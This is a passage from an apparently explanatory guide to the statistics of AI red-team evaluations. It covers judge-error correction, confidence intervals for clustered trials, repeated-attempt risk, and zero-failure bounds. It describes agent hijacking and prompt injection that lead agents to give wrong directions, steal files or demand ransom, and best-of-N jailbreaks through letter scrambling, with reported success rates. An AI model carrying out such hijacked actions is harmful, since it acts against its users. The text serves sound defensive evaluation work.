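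When the conditions aren't met, a red team can still report what happened in its own trials and compare each attack with its own control. It can sometimes make a fair comparison by recalculating both rates under the same rule, but only if the logs contain every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

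The plant's reviewers can read 200 answers, but a larger test may need a language model as judge. When the team tries one on the same attacked trials, it flags 41 (20.5%) as failures, compared with the 36 the reviewers found.

To correct the judge's count, the team needs to know its sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of safe answers it leaves unflagged. The team measures both on a separate calibration set of answers that people have already scored. The judge flags 90 of 100 failures and leaves 95 of 100 safe answers unflagged, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95.

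If *p* now stands for the true share of failures and *q* for the share flagged, then

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

The first part is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the valve test, this is (0.205 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.155/0.85, or 18.2%, close to the reviewers' 18%. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which trials the judge got wrong. If people checked only the 41 flagged trials, they would remove the false alarms but miss the three or four failures that such a judge typically overlooks.

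Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. The plant's judge overestimates failure rates below one third and underestimates those above it, because only above that point does it miss more failures than it wrongly flags safe answers. The error also affects comparisons with the control. If the true rates were 20% under attack and zero without it, the judge would flag about 22% and 5%, reducing the difference from 20 percentage points to 17. Lee and colleagues add that the uncertainty in the final estimate must include the uncertainty from the calibration set.

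The correction has limits:

- **A poor judge.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If it were 0.1, a one-point change in the share flagged would move the estimate by ten points.
- **A judge that flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations. Without human checks, that result can't rule out a high failure rate, because the judge may simply miss failures.
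- **Mismatched units.** The same study had measured sensitivity by types of failure, whereas the correction needed it for individual turns of conversation. The plant's team should likewise measure sensitivity per trial if it counts flagged trials.

*ScopeBench* (2026) handles a judge that flags too much by reporting three figures: the violations that a mechanical check confirmed, the total including the judge's flags, and a corrected estimate. It uses the corrected estimate to check the main results, so readers can see how much those results depend on the correction.

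### When judges disagree

A judge's errors can also differ between the systems it scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

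The plant could have this problem within one test. If late updates make the assistant hedge more, and the judge often misreads hedged answers, the judge's error rates will be higher under attack than in the control. The team should therefore measure them separately in each condition.

A judge model can agree closely with people overall and still favour some models or miss failures. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score written responses to harmful requests and had two people check 672 of the 6,720. The people agreed with each other on 99.26%, and the judge matched their final decision on 99.55%. These figures are reassuring, but they combine all the systems, and some of the responses came from agents running GPT-4o. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models can favour their own output, so separate figures for each model would have been useful. Agreement can also be high because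 failures are rare. If 2% of answers are failures, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 98% of the time.

People disagree too, especially about answers such as "valve A, unless the plan has changed". The correction formula treats human scores as correct, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle disputes. At the plant, a third reviewer who doesn't know the trial's condition decides any disputed trial. The team also reports how many trials both original reviewers marked as failures and how many at least one of them did. If these counts are far apart, the written rules need revising before the next test.

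## Estimating the probability of success

The plant's reviewers found a wrong direction in 36 of the 200 attacked trials. If the team ran another 200 trials, it might find 29 or 41. The team has to decide which parts of the test could have turned out differently before it can turn its count into a probability.

### What varies and what the estimate describes

Scenarios, users, the model's answers and the attacker's attempts can all vary, but an estimate covers only the variation that the team sampled. The valve test samples scenarios and answers, but not live technicians or different attacks. The 18% therefore applies only to this assistant under a two-minute delay.

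The choice of attack can affect the estimated probability of success more than anything else. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks and tested them on the others, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. Both figures may be accurate, but a margin of error around the 11% would not have indicated how well the new attacks would do, because it applies only to the existing attack.

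The team also has to say whether it is interested only in its 40 scenarios or is using them as a sample of a larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The managers need an estimate of generalized accuracy because they care about future jobs.

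*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the second kind of estimate possible by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from an unseen, unlimited population. This assumption is useful but often untrue. The plant's team wrote its own scenarios, and if it favoured awkward pipe layouts, its results will apply to a plant with more of them than the real one has. Drawing scenarios at random from last year's work orders would make the assumption more plausible.

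### The binomial model and the Wilson interval

The calculation is easiest when each trial involves a different person. In Wang and colleagues' headset study, 22 of 26 participants took a virtual block for a real one at least once. The binomial model treats these as 26 independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success. The chance of exactly *x* successes in *n* trials is

C(*n*, *x*) × *p*<sup>*x*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *x*</sup>,

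where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* trials succeed. Some people are easier to fool than others, but this doesn't break the model if the researchers recruit people independently and each person contributes one result. *p* is then the average over the population.

Many values of *p* could have produced 22 successes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The Wilson interval does this by keeping every value of *p* that lies close enough to the observed share *p̂*:

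|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true probability. Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

{*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)]} / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 22 of 26, *p̂* is 0.846 and the interval is 0.802 ± 0.137, or 66% to 94%. Reporting only "85%" would greatly overstate the precision of a result from 26 people.

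Miller uses a simpler interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 standard errors, with *p̂* in place of *p* in the standard error. This works well for large tests but poorly for small ones or for rates near 0% or 100%. It gives 71% to 98% for the 22 of 26 participants. All 26 participants touched at least one virtual block, so the simpler interval for that result is 100% to 100%, which would mean that no other participant could behave differently. The Wilson interval is 87% to 100%.

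Neither interval accounts for a biased sample, a misleading task or a judge's mistakes. The 66% to 94% interval applies to people like those Wang and colleagues recruited, doing the same task with the same headset.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Applied to the valve test's 36 failures in 200 trials, the Wilson formula gives 13.3% to 23.9%. This interval is too narrow, because the 200 trials aren't independent. The failures came from only ten scenarios:

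| Scenarios | Failures in five attacked runs of each | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

If a scenario fails in its first run, the team can expect more failures in the next four. Those later runs give little new information about how often other scenarios would fail.

The team can measure how alike runs of the same scenario are by splitting the variance in outcomes into two parts. The estimated variance between runs of the same scenario averages 0.060, and the variance between the scenarios' true failure rates is about 0.090. The within-scenario correlation is the between-scenario share of the total, 0.090/(0.090 + 0.060) = 0.60. It would be zero if runs of one scenario were no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and one if all five runs of a scenario always agreed.

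With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.4.

The 200 trials therefore give about as much information as 200/3.4 ≈ 59 independent trials. With *n* = 58.8 and *p̂* = 0.18, the Wilson interval is 10.2% to 29.7%, nearly twice as wide as before.

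If the team wanted to know only how often the assistant fails on these 40 scenarios, variation between scenarios would not add uncertainty, and the interval would be about 14.6% to 21.4%. The original interval of 13.3% to 23.9% is too wide for these 40 scenarios and too narrow for future jobs.

This error is common in published work. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study from the same year found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The plant's standard error would have been about 46% too small. Miller found that the size of the problem varies greatly between tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment increased it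 by only 10%.

A small correlation between runs of the same scenario can matter if each scenario has many runs. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so 3,000 trials would give about as much information as 500 independent ones.

The two parts of the variance also show how the team could have spent its time better. The variance of the overall rate is (0.090 + 0.060/*m*) divided by the number of scenarios, and the table shows the resulting standard error under different plans.

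| Scenarios | Attacked runs of each | Attacked trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.7 points |

Adding scenarios would improve the estimate a lot, whereas running the same 40 scenarios four times as often would barely improve it. However, someone has to write the new scenarios, and running each one only once can't show whether a failure is a fluke or happens nearly every time. If the team mainly wants the average, running 100 scenarios twice each would be a reasonable compromise.

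Some teams reduce the variation between runs by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance in that chance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The plant would also be testing the assistant at a setting it doesn't use in practice.

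Experiments with people have the same problem whenever someone contributes more than one result. If 20 technicians each worked through the same ten scenarios, results from the same technician would be related, as would results from the same scenario. A generalised linear mixed model, which NIST recommends considering, can estimate both kinds of variation at once. It is often more precise than a simple average but makes more assumptions, usually including that difficulty follows a bell curve. That would be doubtful at the plant, where 30 scenarios never failed and the other ten failed most of the time.

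### The difference from the control

In the 200 control trials, where the update arrived on time, the assistant gave six wrong directions, a rate of 3%. The delay therefore seems to have raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points. The six errors occurred in six different scenarios, none of which failed under attack.

Because both conditions used the same scenarios, the team can work out a difference for each one, subtracting the control rate from the attack rate:

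- six scenarios have a difference of +80 points;
- four have +60 points;
- six have −20 points;
- 24 have no difference.

Across the 40 scenarios, the average is 15 points and the standard deviation is 34.4, so the standard error is 34.4/√40 ≈ 5.4 points. A 95% interval based on the *t* distribution extends 2.02 standard errors on each side, from about 4 to 26 points.

If the team had treated all 400 trials as independent, the interval would have been about 9 to 21 points. The managers had agreed to make the assistant reread the plan if the delay added at least five points. The wrong interval lies entirely above that threshold, but the correct one includes values just below it. The managers should have decided in advance whether the estimate or the whole interval had to reach five points. Waiting for the whole interval to reach it would leave the assistant unchanged even though the best estimate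 is three times the threshold, which is hard to justify when the error could send someone to the wrong valve.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because it removes the effect of some scenarios being harder than others. Under Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, though his worked example mistakenly gives a reduction of a third. At the plant, pairing slightly increased the standard error, from 5.2 to 5.4 points, because the control failures happened in scenarios where the system did not fail under attack. With only six control failures, that pattern may be due to chance. The team should still report the paired result, because it planned a paired test and choosing the narrower interval afterwards would make the result look more certain than it is.

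The *t* interval is approximate, especially because more than half of the differences are zero. The team can check it with a bootstrap, which draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of these averages form an interval. Each draw must keep all ten runs of a scenario together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes the same precaution with questions and their paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can calculate clustered and paired intervals from a table of results.

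### When an attacker can try again

The valve attacker has one attempt per job, but others may have several. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.18 and *k* = 5, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or 62.9%. But when the team ran each of the 40 scenarios five times, only 10 (25%) failed at least once.

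The formula is inaccurate because the scenarios have different probabilities of failure. A scenario that fails 80% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in five attempts, but its later failures add nothing to the number of scenarios that have failed. Of the 36 failures, 26 were repeats of this kind. Further attempts on a scenario that never fails also add nothing. For a given average probability, variation between scenarios always lowers the expected number that fail at least once.

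The formula does work for an attacker who delays one update in each of five jobs, if the jobs are a random sample of the plant's work. Each attempt then has an independent 18% chance of hitting a vulnerable job and succeeding, so the chance of at least one wrong direction is 62.9%. The ends of the clustered interval give a range of 42% to 83%. A report should therefore specify whether "five attempts" means five at one job or one at each of five jobs.

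Variation between cases also explains the Llama 2 result from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which more random output raised the best-of-49 success rate but not the average. Many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. A small chance of success on each attempt adds little to the average, but it matters over 49 attempts because only one needs to succeed.

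### Measurements at several attempt counts

CAISI measured the effect of repetition on five tasks that an attacker might give a hijacked agent. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The formula would have predicted almost exactly 100%.

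Several later tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, also reported results for different numbers of attempts. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the single-attempt success rate.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | 100% |
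| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 safety document. The last three rows are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

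The formula overestimates the risk in every row. For Opus 4.5, the error is small at ten attempts and large at 100, because early attempts succeed in the easiest cases and leave the attacker with harder ones. But a single-attempt rate on its own would be even more misleading. An attacker with 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded about 13 times as often as an attacker with one.

The rows don't rank the models fairly, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. The last three rows share a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, but Anthropic selected those attacks because they had worked against several models, so the rates don't show how often typical attacks succeed. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol through its public service, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would tend to favour Sol, so they can't explain why it did worse.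 The attacks also cover only 28 scenarios, so they are a much smaller sample of tasks than their number suggests.

The probability of success also depends on the setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen, attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A plant whose assistant reads images from a headset shouldn't rely on a result from coding tasks.

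VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5. A single score doesn't show how much the scenarios varied, so readers can't use it to work out the risk from repeated attempts.

It can also be unclear what a percentage counts. In browser tests of Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported a success rate of 1.4%. This is the share of attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the successes were concentrated in a few environments or spread over many. To estimate how many of its own systems an attacker might eventually break into, a company would need to know how many environments had at least one successful attack.

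### Predicting the effect of more attempts

A team may want to estimate what 1,000 attempts would achieve when it can run only 100. The overall formula usually gives too high an answer. Applying the formula to each scenario's own failure rate and averaging the results tends to give too low an answer. The plant's 30 safe scenarios each had no failures in five runs, so this method predicts that they will never fail, although some of them might fail once in 50 runs.

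Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling the variation between cases. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. If *R<sub>n</sub>* is the share of cases with at least one success in *n* attempts, the predicted share for a larger number *N* is

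*R<sub>N</sub>* ≈ 1 − (1 − *R<sub>n</sub>*)(*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>.

A small *α* means that many cases have a probability of success close to zero, so the attacker gains slowly from further attempts. One remark in the paper states the opposite, which contradicts the formula.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three ways of attacking, two chat models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts and checked the predictions against the measured rates. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the method that applies the formula to each request separately. The largest average error for any combination was about six points.

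Which attack works best can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in a request worked less often on the first attempt than adding text written by a model trained for the purpose. By 15 attempts, the random changes worked more often, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the added text, according to one of the judges. A red team that compared only first attempts would have chosen the less effective attack for simulating a persistent attacker.

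A Beta distribution with the valve test's average and correlation has an *α* of about 0.12. For 50 attempts per scenario, the prediction is 1 − 0.75 × (5/50)<sup>0.12</sup>, or 43%. The overall formula predicts almost 100%, and the formula applied to each scenario predicts 25%. The 43% is more plausible than either, but it depends heavily on the assumed curve, because five runs are too few to distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that fails 2% of the time. The Beta distribution also predicts that 31% of scenarios would fail at least once in five runs, whereas 25% did.

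The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so its prediction would be too low for an attacker who learns from failures and too high for one who triggers an alarm. Feng and colleagues tested single requests to chat models. They did not test agents with memory, whose owners may notice repeated strange messages.

The judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of each attempt, so a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags counts as a success. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of completely safe requests after 1,000 attempts at each. The team should have people check at least the first flagged answer in each scenario.

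Before relying on a prediction, the team can test it on data it already has. With 100 attempts per scenario, it can fit the model to the first 20, predict the result for all 100, and compare the prediction with what happened. It can also run 1,000 attempts on a few scenarios chosen at random, because choosing scenarios that have already failed would make the attack look too strong. If curves that fit the first 100 attempts equally well predict very different results for 1,000, the team should report the range or run more attempts.

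### From a misled agent to a wrong action

The valve test ends when the assistant answers, but the managers also want to know how often a technician would close valve A. The probability of both events is

P(assistant names A) × P(technician closes A, given that the assistant named A).

The second probability has to be measured with technicians who have just received the wrong direction. If technicians follow the assistant on 95% of ordinary jobs, using that rate gives 18% × 95%, or 17%, which would be too high if they often notice that a wrong direction contradicts the labels on the pipes. The team therefore plays 30 of the 36 wrong directions at a practice panel, each to a different technician. Nine of the 30 technicians close valve A, so the combined estimate is 18% × 30%, or 5.4%.

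The second test also has to use the situations where the assistant fails. If the team had staged wrong directions in all 40 scenarios, technicians might have followed only 15% of them. The assistant may fail mainly when two valves have similar names, which is also when errors are hardest for technicians to spot. Multiplying 18% by 15% would then give 2.7%, half of the correct figure.

The combined estimate is less certain than either part. Each part has a standard error of about 28% of its estimate, so the combined standard error is √(0.28² + 0.28²), or about 40% of the combined estimate. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval is roughly 2.5% to 12%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the 30 directions came from at most ten scenarios.

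Rates from unrelated studies can't be multiplied to estimate the probability of a sequence of events. Multiplying the phone agents' 67.2% by the headset users' 85% gives 57%, but this isn't the probability of any event, because the headset users weren't responding to those phone agents.

The 5.4% also applies only if the attacker has already delayed the update. To estimate how many technicians will close the wrong valve in a year, the managers would need to know how often such delays occur, which the red team didn't measure. They would also have to add the times when a technician closes valve A even though the assistant correctly named B.

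The team could avoid the multiplication by running the whole sequence with live technicians. At a rate of 5.4%, 200 attacked trials would produce only about 11 wrong closures, so the estimate would be imprecise unless the team ran many more trials. Technicians who took part several times might also learn to distrust the assistant, so each should take part only once or twice.

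## What a test without failures shows

After the valve test, the plant's managers make the assistant reread the plan before every valve instruction. This repair could still fail, for example if the lookup timed out and the assistant answered from memory. The red team writes 40 new scenarios, in case the developers fitted the repair to the old ones, and runs each five times with the two-minute delay. The assistant gives no wrong directions in 200 trials. A system that fails once in a thousand jobs would usually pass this test too, so the result doesn't show that the assistant's true failure rate is zero.

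### An upper bound on the failure rate

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls as *p* rises, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 200 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.5%. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of 200-trial tests. The chance that the rate is below 1.5% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team knew about the repair before the test.

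Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* in large tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

The bound also depends on what counts as an independent trial. In the original valve test, runs of the same scenario tended to have the same outcome. If the five runs of a scenario always agreed, the team would have only 40 independent results, and the bound would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/40</sup>, or 7.2%. The team can't estimate the correlation between runs from the new results, because every run had the same outcome. If it assumes that the correlation is still 0.60, as it was before the repair, and that failure rates across scenarios follow a Beta distribution, the bound is about 3.7%.

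Suppose the managers want to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. The 200 trials are enough if they are all independent, but not if only the 40 scenarios are independent of each other. The team could have avoided this problem by running 59 different scenarios once each. If none had failed, the bound would have been just below 5%, with less than a third as many runs.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an evaluation method reports a signal where none exists. It found no false signals among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Dividing the same components more finely gave no false signals among 54, for an upper bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its main conclusion on the 20 components and a 20% tolerance set in advance.

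An upper bound is a worst case, and managers shouldn't treat it as the best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors, and none has a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives a maximum risk of 3%, but the most likely risk is much closer to zero. They suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which would be 0.4% for the hospital and, for the repaired assistant, 0.2% with 200 independent trials or 1% with 40. They also warn that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism. The managers would exaggerate the danger if they multiplied 7.2% by an upper bound on how often technicians follow a wrong direction.

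### Comparing two possible failure rates

The managers can also use a likelihood ratio to judge how far a clean result should change their minds. The ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it.

If the repair had done nothing, about a quarter of scenarios would still be vulnerable, as in the original test. The chance that none of 40 new scenarios would be vulnerable would then be 0.75<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 100,000. If the repair had worked perfectly, a clean result would be certain. The clean result is very strong evidence that the repair did something. But it is hardly any evidence for the managers on whether the remaining failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, because the chances of 40 clean results at those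 rates are 67% and 82%, a ratio of 0.82.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. This would happen 59.4% of the time if its true failure rate were 0.1%, and 77.1% of the time if the rate were 0.05%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%.

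A smaller test is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 prompts with a probability of only 4.95% (0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.0495), so a test with no failures excludes that rate at the 5% level. The tester would expect about three failures in 299 prompts at that rate, so seeing none would be surprising. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would fail only about half a time on average in 520 prompts.

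The two calculations also differ in that only the likelihood ratio requires a second hypothesis to compare with the 1% rate. If the alternative is 0.5%, the same 299 clean trials give a ratio of 0.22, so the odds of the 1% rate fall to about a fifth of what they were.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean result, the ceiling depends on the number of trials and the two rates under comparison. To reduce the odds of a failure rate *p*, compared with half that rate, to a fraction *τ* of what they were, a test needs about

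*n* ≈ −2 ln *τ* / *p*

clean trials. The table gives Kaur's exact figures.

| Goal | Higher rate is 1% | Higher rate is 0.1% | Higher rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Exclude the higher rate at the 5% level | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut its odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut its odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

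The right goal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the decision-maker should choose the goal in the last row.

A team that can run at most 100,000 trials can't halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failures that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

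### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The failure rate in these calculations belongs to the attack as well as the system, and a better attack can raise it. But what matters is the difference between how often the attack succeeds against an unsafe system (*q*<sub>1</sub>) and against a safe one (*q*<sub>0</sub>). After *n* independent failed attacks, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

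Suppose an attacker blocks both the update and the shared plan, so the assistant cannot learn about valve B. A well-designed assistant and a badly designed one might each name valve A 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1 whether the attack fails (0.1/0.1) or succeeds (0.9/0.9). Despite the high attack success rate, the team learns nothing about which assistant it tested.

Kaur uses invented figures to illustrate the value of a more discriminating attack. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for unsafe versus safe. With a fixed set of prompts that unsafe systems fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to reach the same ratio. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, it would take five failed campaigns to reach a similar ratio,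 0.13.

Each trial is a whole campaign. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, they have run one trial, and counting it as 100 would make a result without failures look far stronger than it is. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker or a fresh random seed.

To measure *q*<sub>1</sub>, the team needs a system it knows to be unsafe. The plant can use the unrepaired assistant and run it on the 40 new scenarios. If the old version fails about as often as before, the new version's clean result is good evidence that the repair worked. If the old version never fails either, the new scenarios may just be easier. Measuring *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder because it requires a system the team already knows to be acceptably safe.

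### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur used these formulas to check whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to support the claims developers base on them. For five of the suites, the table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures.

| Suite | Prompts | Passes with a 1% failure rate | Passes with a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
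| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. The suites are much worse at showing that one model is safer than another. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, they would detect the difference in 14.9% to 59.3% of tests. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

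The audit is about the size of the suites, because Kaur took only the number of prompts from each one. The failure rates are assumptions. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found a similar problem in published evaluations. Several widely cited findings that a model lacked a dangerous capability came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They propose a test that checks the evidence as it accumulates and uses rules fixed in advance to decide when to stop. When the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

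### Where the argument is weakest

Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security company, and other researchers don't appear to have published a reply. The mathematics is elementary and builds on a zero-failure bound published in 1983, so readers can check it, but the assumptions deserve more scrutiny.

The most obvious problem is that the tests may not be independent. Kaur acknowledges that test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a test suite may contain much less information than its size suggests, like the repeated runs in the valve test.

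The number of attempts that can be allowed also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress between them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four steps of a task. They asked how many attempts an agent could make in use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 trials support a limit of 185 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they support a limit of only ten. Both figures assume that no step is easier in use than in the test. They can be wrong if the attempts share a hidden cause, such as a faulty permission that lets the agent through every step.

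The choice of hypotheses also affects how a result looks. Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate, and reports that in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, since more than one failure would be expected at the higher rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.15 after a single failure and 0.07 after a clean result. Both results favour the lower rate, so the clean test isn't outweighing evidence of danger.

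A larger difficulty is that tests differ from everyday use. If a system fails only on inputs that the test leaves out, no number of trials without failures can show that its failure rate in use is low. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were ordinary ones, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks.

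A test may also find no failures because of the instructions the organisers gave. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave the same automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Successful attacks tended to be more common when the instructions included examples and less common when they defined the harm.

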